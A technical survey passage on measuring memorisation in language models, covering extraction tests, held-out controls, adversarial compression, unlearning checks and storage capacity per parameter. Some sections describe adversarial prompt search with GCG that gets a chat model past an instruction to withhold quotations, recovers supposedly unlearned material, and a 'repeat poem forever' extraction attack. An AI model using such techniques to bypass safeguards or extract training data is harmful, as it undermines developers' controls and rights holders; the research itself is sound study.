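Exact matching also rejects copies that readers would recognise. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, give an example from *The Great Gatsby*. They prompted Meta's Llama 1 13B with the start of the sentence about Tom and Daisy being careless people. The greedy continuation differed from the book only by ending with an ellipsis instead of a full stop. That version had a probability of 0.1477, and the exact text had a probability of 0.1431. A third version, two edits from the original, had a probability of 0.0671. These three versions alone give the model a 36% chance of producing a recognisable copy of the sentence.

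Near-verbatim extraction counts every continuation within a set distance of the true suffix. The usual measure is the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. Cooper and colleagues allow up to five token edits. This is easy with greedy decoding, which produces only one continuation to compare. With random sampling, the tester has to add up the probabilities of all the continuations within that distance, and there are far too many to check. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, replacing at most two tokens of a 50-token suffix already gives more than 10¹² possible suffixes, and each would need its own pass through the model.

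An alternative is to sample many times and count the near matches, but estimating small probabilities this way takes too many samples to be practical for thousands of passages. If the near matches have a total probability of 0.01, about 300 samples give a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Reliably estimating a total probability of 0.001 takes about 100,000 samples for a single passage.

Cooper and colleagues instead adapted beam search, a method for finding several highly probable continuations at once. Starting from the prefix, it keeps up to 20 partial continuations. At each step it tries each of the 40 most probable next tokens after each one, which gives up to 800 candidates, and keeps the 20 most probable. After the last step it keeps all 800. The exact probability of each is known, so the tester adds up the probabilities of those within five edits of the true suffix. The sum is a lower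 bound on the total probability of a near match, since it includes only some of the near matches and counts each one once. This takes about as much computation as drawing 20 samples. For the sentence about Tom and Daisy, the bound was 0.716, five times the probability of the exact text.

Beam search isn't guaranteed to find most of the probability, but code lengths help to explain why it often does. Any token that isn't the model's top choice has a probability of at most 1/2, so encoding it takes at least one bit. A continuation with a probability of 0.001 has a code length of just under 10 bits, so it can depart from the top choice at most nine times in 50 tokens. Such continuations stay close to the most probable path, and beam search explores the paths near it. For one passage from *The Great Gatsby* with a total probability of only about 0.01, the bound was 89.4% of the estimate from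 10,000 samples.

Cooper and colleagues compared the four kinds of test on 10,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of OLMo 2 32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The table shows the percentage of passages that each test extracted.

| Test | Exact match | Within five edits |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 0.61% | 1.62% |
| Probability of at least 0.001 | 1.42% | 2.57% |

The figures in the second row are lower bounds, because the beam search may miss some passages. Even so, the most inclusive test found about four times as many passages as the standard one. The differences from the original text were often trivial to a reader, and a typical one was a space after a dash. For Llama 2 70B, a model with 70 billion parameters, 1,606 overlapping passages from *The Great Gatsby* met the threshold only when Cooper and colleagues allowed for edits. For 1,289 of these, the exact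 suffix had a probability of zero. One passage with no chance of coming out exactly had a probability above 0.85 of coming out with small changes.

### False positives and held-out text

A model can also reproduce training text that it has not memorised. It may continue a count from 1 to 100, or a phrase that the prefix repeats, whether or not that text was in its training data. Similarly, a model that can multiply may produce the digits of 2¹⁰⁰.

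A model can also reproduce a passage it hasn't memorised by copying it from the prompt. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked the chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat the openings of Wikipedia articles. The model was copying from the prompt, so it succeeded about as often on articles written after its training data ended (70.6%) as on articles in its training data (70.1%).

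Running the same test on held-out text of the same kind shows how often it succeeds for reasons other than memorisation, since the model can't have memorised text it never saw. Hayes and colleagues used this control to check whether a large number of samples would eventually produce any email. They compared the Enron emails with 10,000 emails from another collection that Pythia had not seen. Of the Enron suffixes, 4.4% had at least a 90% chance of appearing within 500,000 samples, compared with 0.3% of the unseen ones. The comparison is approximate because the two collections may differ in how predictable their emails are, but a gap this wide is hard to explain without memorisation.

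For a closer match, Cooper and colleagues took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from OLMo 2's training data and 5,000 held-out passages from articles dated after the training cutoff. They applied the greedy test with a 50-token prefix. With a 10-token suffix, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages. The false-positive rate they calculated from the held-out passages was 1.84%, so memorisation isn't needed to explain about a quarter of the apparent extraction. With a one-token suffix, the model was right on 65% of the training passages and 58% of the held-out ones. With a 50-token suffix, it reproduced 0.74% of the training passages and one held-out passage, which contained text from before the cutoff.

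For probabilistic extraction, held-out text can also set the threshold. Suppose the tester calculates *q* for 5,000 held-out passages and uses the fifth-highest value as the threshold. If a new passage was absent from the training data and the tester selected it in the same way, its *q* is equally likely to take any rank among the 5,001 values, so the probability that it exceeds the threshold is at most 5/5,001, or about 0.1%. This bound holds however the values of *q* are distributed, but it applies to each passage separately, so someone who tests thousands of unseen passages should still expect a few false alarms.

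With this method, the threshold for 10-token suffixes was 0.95, because the model could guess some held-out suffixes almost with certainty. For 50-token suffixes it was about 0.000009, or 17 bits. After subtracting the expected 0.1% of false positives, Cooper and colleagues found evidence of memorisation in 1.06% of the training passages with the short suffix and 2.64% with the long one, even though the model reproduced the long suffix much less often under greedy decoding.

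The control requires held-out text that the model has not seen and that is about as predictable as the training text. A recent article may quote an old one, and a model that completes the quotation may well have memorised it. Cooper and colleagues found 12 such passages among their 5,000. When the threshold was the highest value of *q* in the held-out set, the strictest choice, removing these 12 raised the estimated share of memorised passages from 0.44% to 3.06%. Such contamination can make the threshold too high, so that the test misses memorised passages. If the held-out text is less predictable than the training text, the threshold is too low and the test counts ordinary passages as memorised.

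### When the two rates are equal

Morris and colleagues ran the held-out control on their networks trained on deduplicated FineWeb text, using greedy decoding and the first half of each 64-token sequence as the prefix. When the training set was very small, the networks reproduced every training sequence. As the training set grew, the extraction rate fell, then levelled off above zero at almost exactly the rate for 10,000 held-out sequences. Morris and colleagues conclude that on sufficiently large deduplicated datasets, all successful extraction comes from generalisation.

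Cooper and colleagues reject this conclusion because Morris and colleagues had not removed near-duplicates of the training text from the held-out sequences, so some of the held-out completions could themselves be memorised. For example, a standard legal notice might occur in both sets with a different company name. The objection is sound, and it means that the held-out rate may overstate generalisation. But it does not make the remaining extraction rate evidence of memorisation, because a test that succeeds equally often on both sets gives no reason to think that the network has memorised the particular sequences in its training set.

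A network can have memorised some of its training data even when the rates are equal. In some of their networks, Morris and colleagues could identify training sequences by their low loss with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, although the extraction rate was zero. Training had shortened the code for these sequences, but not enough for greedy decoding to reproduce them. Their finding also concerns deduplicated text, and real training collections often contain many copies of the same passage, which makes extraction easier.

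### Memorised passages that nobody will see

Comparison with held-out text can reveal memorisation at probabilities far below the usual threshold of 0.001. Cooper and colleagues paired books that were in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B with later books by the same authors, and removed quotations of older works from the later ones. The most probable 50-token suffix in each later book had a *q* between roughly 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹, or a code length of about 70 to 90 bits. A suffix from a training book that takes 60 bits is therefore more predictable than any in the matching later book, which suggests that the model has memorised some of it. This comparison has no known false-positive rate, because it relies on the highest value in a single book.

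For a suffix with a *q* of 10⁻²¹, a 95% chance of sampling it at least once would require about 3 × 10²¹ attempts, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at a thousand per second. Cooper and colleagues therefore propose calling a passage extractably memorised only if its probability exceeds the threshold from held-out text and a user can obtain it within a realistic number of attempts. They use 100,000 attempts as an illustration. The number needed depends on the method, since beam search can sometimes find a passage with about as much computation as 20 samples when random sampling would need thousands.

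Whether a passage comes out also depends on the prompt. The probabilities above all assume that the prompt is the text that precedes the passage in the training data, and a passage that is improbable after that text may be much more probable after another prompt. Cooper and colleagues describe an attack whose prompt is unrelated to the passage. The attacker asks a chat model to repeat the word "poem" forever, and the model eventually starts to output training data. A tester can also search for a prompt that produces a chosen passage, but the search may put words from the passage into the prompt, so it needs a held-out control as well.

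## Finding the shortest prompt that yields a passage

Instead of prompting a model with the text that precedes a passage, Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, let a computer search for the prompt. They count a passage as memorised if a prompt with fewer tokens than the passage makes the model output it exactly under greedy decoding. Their measure is the adversarial compression ratio (ACR):

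ACR = tokens in the passage / tokens in the shortest prompt that yields it.

If the shortest prompt that yields a 20-token passage is 8 tokens long, the ratio is 2.5. Satvaty and colleagues compare the idea to Kolmogorov complexity, with the prompt as the program and the language model as the machine that runs it.

Schwarzschild and colleagues designed their test with courts and regulators in mind. They argue that a judge can follow a comparison of two token counts more easily than one of probabilities. They also wanted a test that developers can't easily evade. A developer can defeat the prefix test by making a chat model refuse to continue a passage. A developer can also rescale the model's output probabilities, which changes every code length but not the greedy output.

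### How the search works

The search program, MiniPrompt, starts with five random tokens and improves them with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method that other researchers developed to make chat models break their safety rules. For each prompt token, GCG uses the gradient to estimate how replacements would affect the loss on the passage, and shortlists the most promising ones. It then tries a random batch of shortlisted replacements, each changing a single token, keeps the best one and repeats.

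GCG takes up to 200 such steps to try to make the model output the passage. If it succeeds, MiniPrompt starts again with one token fewer. If it fails, MiniPrompt adds five tokens and allows 20% more steps. For example, if the search fails with 5 tokens, succeeds with 10, 9 and 8, and then fails with 7, MiniPrompt stops and reports 8. The search takes between a few minutes and about ten hours per passage on a single graphics card, for a model with fewer than 7 billion parameters.

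A 7-token prompt may work even though the search failed to find one. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token prompts, and the search tries only a tiny fraction of them. The reported length is therefore an upper bound on the length of the shortest prompt, and the reported ratio is a lower bound on the true one. The result also depends on the search method. When Schwarzschild and colleagues replaced GCG with a random search that uses no gradients, the random search did slightly worse, but the differences between kinds of text remained.

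### Quotations, encyclopedia text, news and random strings

Schwarzschild and colleagues tested the method on four kinds of text, using the Pythia models, whose training data are public. With Pythia 1.4B, famous quotations had an average ratio of 1.17, and 47% were above 1. Sentences from Wikipedia articles in the training data had a lower average, and the few that counted as memorised were mostly formulaic strings that occur on many web pages, such as a sentence describing a historic apartment building in Indianapolis. The search never found a prompt shorter than the target for sentences from Associated Press articles published after the training data ended, or for 100 strings of 3 to 17 random tokens. Across four Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, larger models compressed more of the quotations.

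The result for random strings was almost certain in advance, because there are far too few short prompts to cover them all, just as there are too few short programs. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so at most about one random string in 50,000 can have a prompt even one token shorter than itself. The chance of finding such a prompt for any of the 100 strings was therefore at most about 0.2%, however good the search was and whatever the model had memorised.

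The news sentences are a better test, because this counting argument doesn't apply to ordinary prose. But another experiment complicates the conclusion that the method never compresses text from outside the training data. Schwarzschild and colleagues had ChatGPT paraphrase 100 famous quotations. The average ratio fell to 0.68, which suggests that the test mostly responds to exact wording. But 11% of the paraphrases had a ratio above 1. Some of these may have stayed very close to the original or matched a version in circulation, and others may be false positives.

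### Models that should have forgotten

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer reproduces certain material, without retraining it from scratch. The simplest way to imitate this is to instruct the model not to reproduce the material, which leaves its weights unchanged. Schwarzschild and colleagues told Llama-2-7B-chat to abstain from giving famous quotations, and it refused a request for one. When they added a few optimised tokens to the request, it produced the quotation. For five quotations, the paper reports average compression ratios of 6.54 with the instruction and 4.74 without it. These figures are probably swapped, because the paper also describes compression as slightly harder with the instruction, which would lower the ratio.

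A second experiment did change the weights. The researchers fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors, and then trained it to get 5% of the answers wrong. After 16 steps it could no longer complete any of those answers exactly, but a considerable share of them still had a ratio above 1. After 20 steps, the model said that one author's parents were an environmental scientist and an architect, when the correct answer was a real estate agent and a doctor.

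They also examined a Llama 2 chat model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. Optimised prompts that contained no information about the answers drew 57% of the correct responses from the original model and 50% from the altered one. The altered model could still answer questions in Russian about the books.

These experiments show convincingly that a failed completion is weak evidence of forgetting. It is harder to say how much the models still remembered, because that requires knowing how often the same search succeeds on a model that never saw the material. For the invented authors, Phi-1.5 before fine-tuning would be such a model. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) instead compares the ratios of texts that a model should have forgotten with those of texts it should have kept. This can show whether unlearning affected the intended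 texts more than the others, but it doesn't provide a baseline from a model that never saw them.

### Compressing a sentence the model had never seen

Cooper and colleagues object that the news sentences were a poor match for famous quotations, and that the controls covered only the Pythia models, not Phi-1.5 or Llama 2. They ran the search on Llama 2 13B with two other remarks. For the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's line about missing all the shots you don't take, the search found a 14-token prompt that yields 17 tokens, a ratio of 1.21. The basketball player Jalen Brunson made the other remark during the 2026 NBA Finals, about three years after Llama 2's release. The search found a 22-token prompt that yields 23 tokens of it, a ratio of 1.05.

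To get these results, Cooper and colleagues had to loosen the condition for success. In 11 of 16 runs with the original code, the model did not reproduce the passage from a prompt that the code had marked as successful. The code checks whether each token of the passage is the model's top choice after the correct preceding tokens, and it stops at the first prompt that passes. That prompt often passes only narrowly, so small numerical differences during actual generation can change one token and then the ones that follow. Cooper and colleagues do not claim that this error affected the published figures. Their looser condition requires the passage's tokens to have a geometric mean probability of at least 0.9. For 23 tokens, that allows a total probability as low as 9%, so greedy decoding might not produce Brunson's remark. Their results therefore show only that a relaxed version of the test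 accepts a sentence the model never saw.

The Brunson prompt also contains many of the remark's words, including "allowed", "worst" and "scenario". Cooper and colleagues suggest adding a penalty to the prompt's length for every token it shares with the passage, though they have not validated this. With a penalty of one token each, just two shared tokens would lower Brunson's ratio to 23/24, while Gretzky's would stay at 1.21 because that prompt shares no words with the quotation.

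### Steering and regularity

Morris and colleagues object more generally that people can coerce a language model into producing almost any string, so a model that produces a string has not necessarily memorised it. *What's the Magic Word?* (2023) shows how easily prompts can steer a model. Prompts of at most ten tokens could make a model choose the correct next token of a Wikipedia text more than 97% of the time. Four prompt tokens were enough to make some of the least likely next tokens the model's top choice.

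Schwarzschild and colleagues accept that an optimised prompt can elicit any output, but they reply that the ratio penalises long prompts. Using four prompt tokens to force a single output token gives a ratio of only 0.25, and forcing a long unfamiliar passage should take a long prompt. This is a good answer, but Brunson's remark suggests that this penalty can be too small when the threshold is 1.

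Even with a limit on prompt length, a model can produce long, regular text that it hasn't memorised. Morris and colleagues give the example of "repeat cat 1000 times", a short prompt with a very long output. Schwarzschild and colleagues raise a similar case, a prompt to count from 1 to 1,000, but place it outside the scope of their work, which is mainly about copyright in creative writing. That exclusion is reasonable for novels, but many training texts are tables, code and forms, where it is harder to tell whether a model has memorised the text or is following a pattern.

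### The cost of the prompt in bits

A free choice among 32,000 tokens carries log₂ 32,000, or about 15 bits, so ten freely chosen tokens carry about 150 bits. An ordinary model that has never seen a 50-token passage may also need about 150 bits to encode it, at 3 bits per token. If a ten-token prompt yields the passage, the ratio of passage length to prompt length is 5, but the prompt may contain as much information as the passage, so the model may not have memorised any of it.

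More generally, a freely chosen prompt saves bits only if the ratio exceeds 15 divided by the passage's bits per token under a reference model. The table gives this break-even ratio for some illustrative values.

| Text | Bits per token under the reference model | Break-even ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 15 | 1 |
| Unusual prose | 5 | 3 |
| Ordinary prose | 3 | 5 |
| Formulaic text | 1 | 15 |

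A threshold of 1 is right for random tokens but too low for everything else. At 15 bits per token, the prompt for Gretzky's line takes 210 bits and the one for Brunson's remark takes 330. An ordinary model would need only about 51 and 69 bits to encode the sentences themselves, at 3 bits per token. By the same calculation, a five-token instruction to repeat "cat" a thousand times saves nothing, despite its ratio of 200. The instruction takes up to 75 bits. If a reference model gives each further "cat" a probability of 0.99, the thousand repetitions take about 15 bits, plus a few more for the first ones.

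However, 15 bits per token is an upper limit, because many different prompts may yield the same passage and the sender can use any of them. Suppose one ten-token prompt in a million works. The sender and receiver can agree on a random list of prompts, and the sender can give the position of the first one that works, which takes about 20 bits instead of 150. Nobody knows what fraction of prompts work for a real passage, so we can't tell from a ratio of 5 whether the prompt saves bits.

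Morris and colleagues regard prompt optimisation as one of many possible compressors and prefer arithmetic coding. Arithmetic coding takes far less computation, since one pass through the model replaces a search that may take hours. The search is still useful for showing that a model can produce a passage that it refuses or fails to continue. For that purpose, the tester should confirm that the model generates the passage from the optimised prompt, and run the same search on similar text that the model has not seen.

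### Where to set the threshold

Schwarzschild and colleagues used a threshold of 1 in their experiments but left the choice open. One alternative they propose is the compression ratio that an ordinary program achieves on the same passage. Gzip is poorly suited to single sentences because its header and trailer take 18 bytes. SMAZ, a compressor designed for short strings, works better. Far fewer of the samples counted as memorised by Pythia 1.4B when SMAZ's ratio was the threshold.

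An ordinary compressor corrects for common words and letter patterns but not for general knowledge. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore also suggest comparing against the compression ratio that arithmetic coding achieves with another language model that certainly never saw the passage. This other model serves as a reference model, but comparing the two ratios directly mixes units, since one counts tokens and the other counts bits or bytes. A 50-token passage might have 200 characters, or 1,600 bits uncompressed. If the reference model encodes it in 150 bits, its compression ratio is 10.7, and only a prompt of four tokens or fewer would beat that. Yet at 15 bits per token, even a nine-token prompt takes only 135 bits, which is shorter than the reference model's encoding. It would be simpler to convert the prompt to bits and compare the code lengths.

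### Does redundant text get memorised more?

Text that repeats the word "cat" many times is easy to compress without a neural network. Researchers have suspected that such redundant text is also easier for a network to memorise, but attempts to predict memorisation from the compressibility of single passages had little success. *Data Compressibility Quantifies LLM Memorization* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much closer relation between compressibility and memorisation for sets of passages.

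They gave models 100-token prefixes from their training data and counted the token edits needed to turn each model's next 50 tokens into the true ones. They call this count the memorisation score, which is 0 for perfect reproduction and rises as the output differs more from the true text. To exclude copying from the prompt, they removed passages whose continuation shared a subsequence of at least 25 tokens with the prefix.

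For single passages, they estimated entropy from how often each token occurred in the continuation. This estimate had a correlation of only about 0.6 with the score. One reason is that the estimate for 50 tokens can't exceed log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits per token, which it reaches when every token is different. Varied passages therefore all have estimates close to this limit, although a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows up to 15.6 bits per token.

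Huang and colleagues therefore pooled all continuations with the same score. For each score from 0 to 50, they counted how often each token occurred in the pool, divided by the total to get its frequency *p*, and calculated the entropy −Σ *p* log₂ *p*. For OLMo 2 7B and almost 300,000 passages, the results lay close to a straight line:

entropy ≈ 3.7 + 0.142 × memorisation score.

The line rises from 3.7 bits at a score of 0 to about 10.8 bits at 50, with a correlation of 0.945. For OLMo 1B the correlation was 0.972. The correlation stayed above 0.9 when the continuation length or the token sampling method changed, but fell to 0.75 for a group of biomedical texts.

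### What the straight line cannot show

The entropy of a pool of passages depends heavily on how much they resemble one another. Pooling 100 copies of a 50-token licence in which every token is different gives an entropy of 5.6 bits, the same as for a single copy. Pooling 100 unrelated passages, each with 50 different tokens and no token in common, gives log₂ 5,000, or 12.3 bits, even though each passage alone also has 5.6 bits. The pooled figure therefore can't be used to predict whether a model has memorised any particular passage, and Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes no predictions for single passages.

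The estimator also ignores the order of the tokens. When Huang and colleagues instead joined the passages in each pool and compressed them with zlib, which looks for repeated strings, the correlation was −0.264. Zlib searches only the preceding 32 kilobytes, so it misses distant repetitions, but the result still gives reason to doubt that redundancy in the usual sense explains the line.

Much of the pattern comes from the number of distinct tokens. In the OLMo 2 experiment, the perfectly reproduced passages used only about 1,000 of them. Dividing each pool's entropy by the maximum possible for its number of distinct tokens reversed the slope, with a correlation of −0.906. Pool size probably contributes too, since well-reproduced passages are rare and a small pool can hold fewer distinct tokens. When Huang and colleagues reduced the whole sample to 250 passages, the line's value at a score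 of 0 dropped to about −6 bits, although entropy can't be negative.

The line also appears in text the model never saw, which is the strongest reason not to read it as a law of memorisation. On about 2,000 passages from LiveBench, a set of test questions newer than OLMo 2's training data, the correlation was 0.965. The passages that OLMo 2 continued almost correctly included tables full of zeros. Predictable text gives low edit distances whether or not a model has memorised it. Huang and colleagues used the line's starting value to tell training sets from unseen ones and got 8 of 10 cases right. Both errors were unseen sets drawn from the same sources as the training data, and their starting values were almost the same as those of the training sets.

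Controlled training gives better evidence about cause, but the results conflict. *Skewed Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) finds memorisation less likely when a prefix has many possible continuations. In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024), researchers trained models on random strings of letters and lowered the entropy of some strings by making the letter "a" more frequent. The models guessed more letters of the low-entropy strings correctly at first, but memorised those strings more slowly than the higher-entropy ones.

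Which strings count as memorised also depends on the measure. Ghosh and colleagues trained a model on two artificial languages and examined it when it had learned each one best. A fixed threshold on the loss classified nearly all the training strings of the low-entropy language as memorised, and none of the high-entropy one. The counterfactual and contextual measures, which subtract a baseline, classified nearly all the high-entropy strings as memorised, but only some of the low-entropy ones. The fixed threshold favours text that was predictable from the start, because the model needs to store only a few bits about it to bring its loss below the threshold.

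## Measuring how many bits a network can hold

Unlike predictable text, random strings have no patterns for a network to learn, so it can shorten their code only by storing them. This makes them useful for measuring a network's capacity, which is the most bits it can store about its data under a given training procedure. Morris and colleagues define capacity as a maximum over all possible sources of data. Nobody can try every source, so they train a network on random strings and enlarge the training set until the number of stored bits stops rising. Dividing that number by the number of parameters gives the capacity in bits per parameter.

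### Random strings

Each string in their main experiment has 64 tokens, drawn independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048. A token therefore carries log₂ 2,048 = 11 bits, and a string carries 64 × 11 = 704 bits. Because the experimenters know the source exactly, they need no reference model. For *N* strings,

stored bits = 704 × *N* − code length of the strings under the trained network.

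Suppose a network trains on 10,000 strings containing about 7 million bits, and encoding them with the trained network takes almost no bits. The network has stored about 7 million bits, but it may have had room for more. If the same network trains on 50,000 strings, which contain 35.2 million bits, and encoding them still takes 10.1 million bits, it has stored 25.1 million. If it also stores 25.1 million when trained on 100,000 strings, that figure is the plateau.

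Morris and colleagues used transformers, the type of network behind most current language models. A transformer passes its input through a stack of layers, and its width is how many numbers it uses to represent each token between layers. Their networks had one to eight layers and followed the design of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. They trained each network for a million steps, with 2,048 strings per step, and repeated the training with five random seeds for every dataset size.

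Networks trained in bfloat16, which uses 16 bits for each number, had an average capacity of 3.51 bits per parameter. Individual networks ranged from 2.86 to 3.94. The two lowest values came from the most lopsided shapes, a single layer of width 256 and eight layers of width 32.

The largest network in this comparison had 6.86 million parameters and stored 25.1 million bits (3.1 megabytes), or about 3.65 bits per parameter. That is equivalent to about 35,650 strings of 704 bits each. A caption in the paper gives the capacity of a network this size as 23.9 megabytes, but its weights occupy only 13.7 megabytes in bfloat16.

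To check that the plateau doesn't depend on the form of the strings, Morris and colleagues fixed the number of strings at 4,096 and varied their length from 4 to 256 tokens. They predicted that a network would store the whole dataset if it fit and otherwise fill its capacity. The stored total grew in step with string length up to 32 tokens and levelled off from 64 tokens on. The prediction was off by 1.7% on average, and by 1.8% when they varied the vocabulary instead.

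The plateau appears only if training lasts long enough. A million steps with 2,048 strings each make about 2 billion presentations. In a set of 35,650 strings, each string is presented about 57,000 times, but in a set of 8 million, only 256 times. When Morris and colleagues examined the progress of training, the totals for their two largest sets, of 4 and 8 million strings, were about 18% and 45% below the plateau. They expect further training would have brought both closer. Someone who tested only very large datasets would therefore underestimate the capacity.

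### Synthetic biographies

Random strings have to be stored token by token, but a fact can be worded in many ways. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many facts a network can learn from invented biographies of up to 20 million people. They drew each name from 160 million possibilities and chose a pronoun, birth date, birth city, university, subject of study and employer at random. These six attributes have about 2.1 × 10¹⁴ possible combinations, so they carry 47.6 bits per person. The biographies also give the city where the person works, but this adds no bits because the employer determines it.

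The average loss over a biography is a poor measure of this knowledge because most of its words are standard phrases. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore add up the loss only over the tokens that state the name and the attributes. In bits, the knowledge stored per person is

(log₂ 160,000,000 − code length of the name) + (47.6 − code length of the attributes).

For example, suppose a network has learned the biographies of one million people perfectly. Given a name, it needs no bits for the attributes. The next name is unpredictable, so the best the network can do is divide its probability equally among the million names, which gives each a code length of 19.93 bits. Without training, the network would need log₂ 160,000,000 = 27.25 bits for a name. It has therefore stored about 7.3 bits per name and 47.6 bits per set of attributes, or 54.9 million bits in total. If it still needed 10 bits for each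 person's attributes, the total would be 44.9 million.

Allen-Zhu and Li prove that weights that reach such losses on randomly generated biographies must hold at least this many bits, apart from small terms. The proof depends on the randomness, because a designer could build a fixed dataset into the program that runs the network instead of storing it in the weights.

An exposure is one occurrence of a fact during training, whatever the wording. After 1,000 exposures per fact, networks with 1 million to 500 million parameters reached a peak of at least 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. Networks whose dataset contained no more than 1.8 bits per parameter learned almost all of it. By this rule, about 30 million parameters are enough for the million people in the example. After only 100 exposures, the peak was about 1 bit per parameter.

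A fact can get a thousand exposures in fewer than a thousand passes over the data, because the data can contain it many times in different sentences. Rewording did not reduce capacity. Capacity was slightly lower when each person had only one fixed text, which Allen-Zhu and Li attribute to the network also storing sentence structure. In their earlier work, networks trained on such fixed texts could recite the facts but could hardly answer questions about them. A bit count taken from the original wording therefore doesn't show whether the network can use the facts elsewhere.

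### Precision and unused bits

A parameter in bfloat16 takes up 16 bits, so a capacity of 3.51 bits per parameter is less than a quarter of the available space. When Morris and colleagues repeated their measurements in float32, which uses 32 bits per parameter, the average capacity rose by only 9%, from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li rounded the weights of trained networks to fewer bits (quantisation). Rounding from 16 bits to 8 had a negligible effect on capacity, even in networks that already stored 2 bits per parameter. Rounding to 4 bits reduced capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. A 4-bit weight could in principle still hold 2 bits, so the loss may come from the rounding method. Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that good 4-bit networks may require rounding during training.

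### Stored facts and parameters in use

Many large models use a mixture-of-experts design, which splits parts of the network into blocks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. Allen-Zhu and Li tested networks with 32 experts per layer that used 8.8% of their parameters on any one token. Counting all parameters, these networks had a capacity per parameter 1.3 times lower than that of ordinary networks after 1,000 exposures, and 1.5 times lower after 100. They could therefore use nearly all their parameters for storage, even though each token used only a small share of them.

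A looped language model runs each token through the same layers several times. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, found that looping made models better at combining facts but left their capacity unchanged at about 2 bits per parameter.

Some evidence suggests that this also holds for models trained on real text. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) asked 93 models with published parameter counts, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion, about increasingly obscure facts. Accuracy rose roughly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count. Among mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters explained 67% of the variation in accuracy, and the number used per token explained 41%. These results support the importance of total size but not any particular number of bits per parameter, because accuracy on questions can't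 be converted into stored bits.

### Junk data

The composition of the training data can affect storage much more than the network's design does. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the biographies they wanted a network to learn with junk, which made up seven eighths of the tokens. The junk was biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the network to learn much about them. After 100 exposures to each useful biography, the network stored about a twentieth as much about them as it did without junk. Even after 1,000 exposures, it stored less, by a factor of 1.3, than it had after 100 exposures without junk.

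The junk slowed down the learning of everything else. It did not fill the network, because the network learned almost nothing from it. When the junk instead repeated the biographies of only 1,000 people, it did no harm. Marking the start of every useful biography with a special token reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this token to a web address such as wikipedia.org at the top of a page, which a network can learn to associate with text worth storing.

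A network trained on ordinary web pages may therefore store far less than 2 bits per parameter about the facts that someone cares about.

### Facts and the width of the network

In *How Much Information Can We Fit Inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) fixed a set of facts and looked for the narrowest network that could recall all of them. Each fact linked a subject to an object through a relation, as in "Paris, capital of, France", but they chose the objects at random. Every subject had three relations, so *n* entities made *N* = 3*n* facts of log₂ *n* bits each. The networks had a single layer, and a fact counted as memorised if the network ranked the correct object first.

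For between 45 and 49,920 facts, the minimum width *d* closely followed

*d* = 2.756 × ln(*N* + 80.6) − 10.09,

where ln is the natural logarithm. Doubling a large number of facts thus adds only about 1.9 to the width. Basareh and colleagues also tried fitting a straight line and power laws, and a statistical test rejected them. They conclude that the number of facts a transformer can memorise grows exponentially with its width, and that language models may have substantially greater capacity than earlier studies estimated.

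The smallest network that memorised their largest dataset must have stored most of the information in its vocabulary parameters. The dataset has 16,640 entities and 49,920 facts, which contain 49,920 × log₂ 16,640, or about 700,000 bits. The network had a width of 19, so its layer and a few other parameters outside the vocabulary had 12 × 19² + 15 × 19 = 4,617 parameters. Even if training had used every bit of each 32-bit parameter, these could hold only about 148,000 bits.

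The rest of the information must be in the embedding table, which holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. Each entity and relation in this experiment is its own token, so the table has 16,643 rows of 19 numbers, or 316,217 parameters. The other 4,617 parameters bring the network's total to 320,834, so it holds about 2.2 bits per parameter. Dividing the roughly 42 bits in one entity's three facts by the 19 numbers in its row gives the same figure.

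The logarithm describes the length of each row, while the number of rows grows in proportion to the number of facts. Basareh and colleagues report both counts. With all parameters included, capacity rose from 0.72 bits per parameter for the smallest dataset to between 2.04 and 2.19 for every dataset with at least 1,560 facts, and seemed to be levelling off. This is close to the result for biographies, so the exponential growth is no reason to expect larger networks to hold many more bits per parameter.

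Ordinary language models have a fixed vocabulary and can't add a row to the table for every new entity. Basareh and colleagues also reduced the vocabulary while keeping the number of facts at 9,216. With 9,216 entities and one relation, a layer width of 6 was enough. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the table had far fewer rows, and the layer needed a width of 45 to make up for it. Counting all parameters, the first network stores about 2.2 bits per parameter and the second about 1.8.

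Adding layers gave a similar result. At a width of 8, a network with one layer memorised up to 730 facts on average, and one with 16 layers memorised 4,850. Both stored about 2 bits per parameter, averaged over all parameters. The number of facts grew less than sevenfold with sixteen times as many layers because much of the smaller network's storage was in its embedding table, which did not grow sixteenfold.

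The figure of 2 bits per parameter varies with the network's design. Basareh and colleagues repeated the width experiment with the more recent OLMo-3 design, which memorised 6,240 facts at a width of 6, while the GPT-2 design needed a width of about 14. Even if we count separate embedding tables for input and output, the OLMo-3 network stored at least 2.7 bits per parameter, compared with 2.1 for the GPT-2 design.

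### Lower figures

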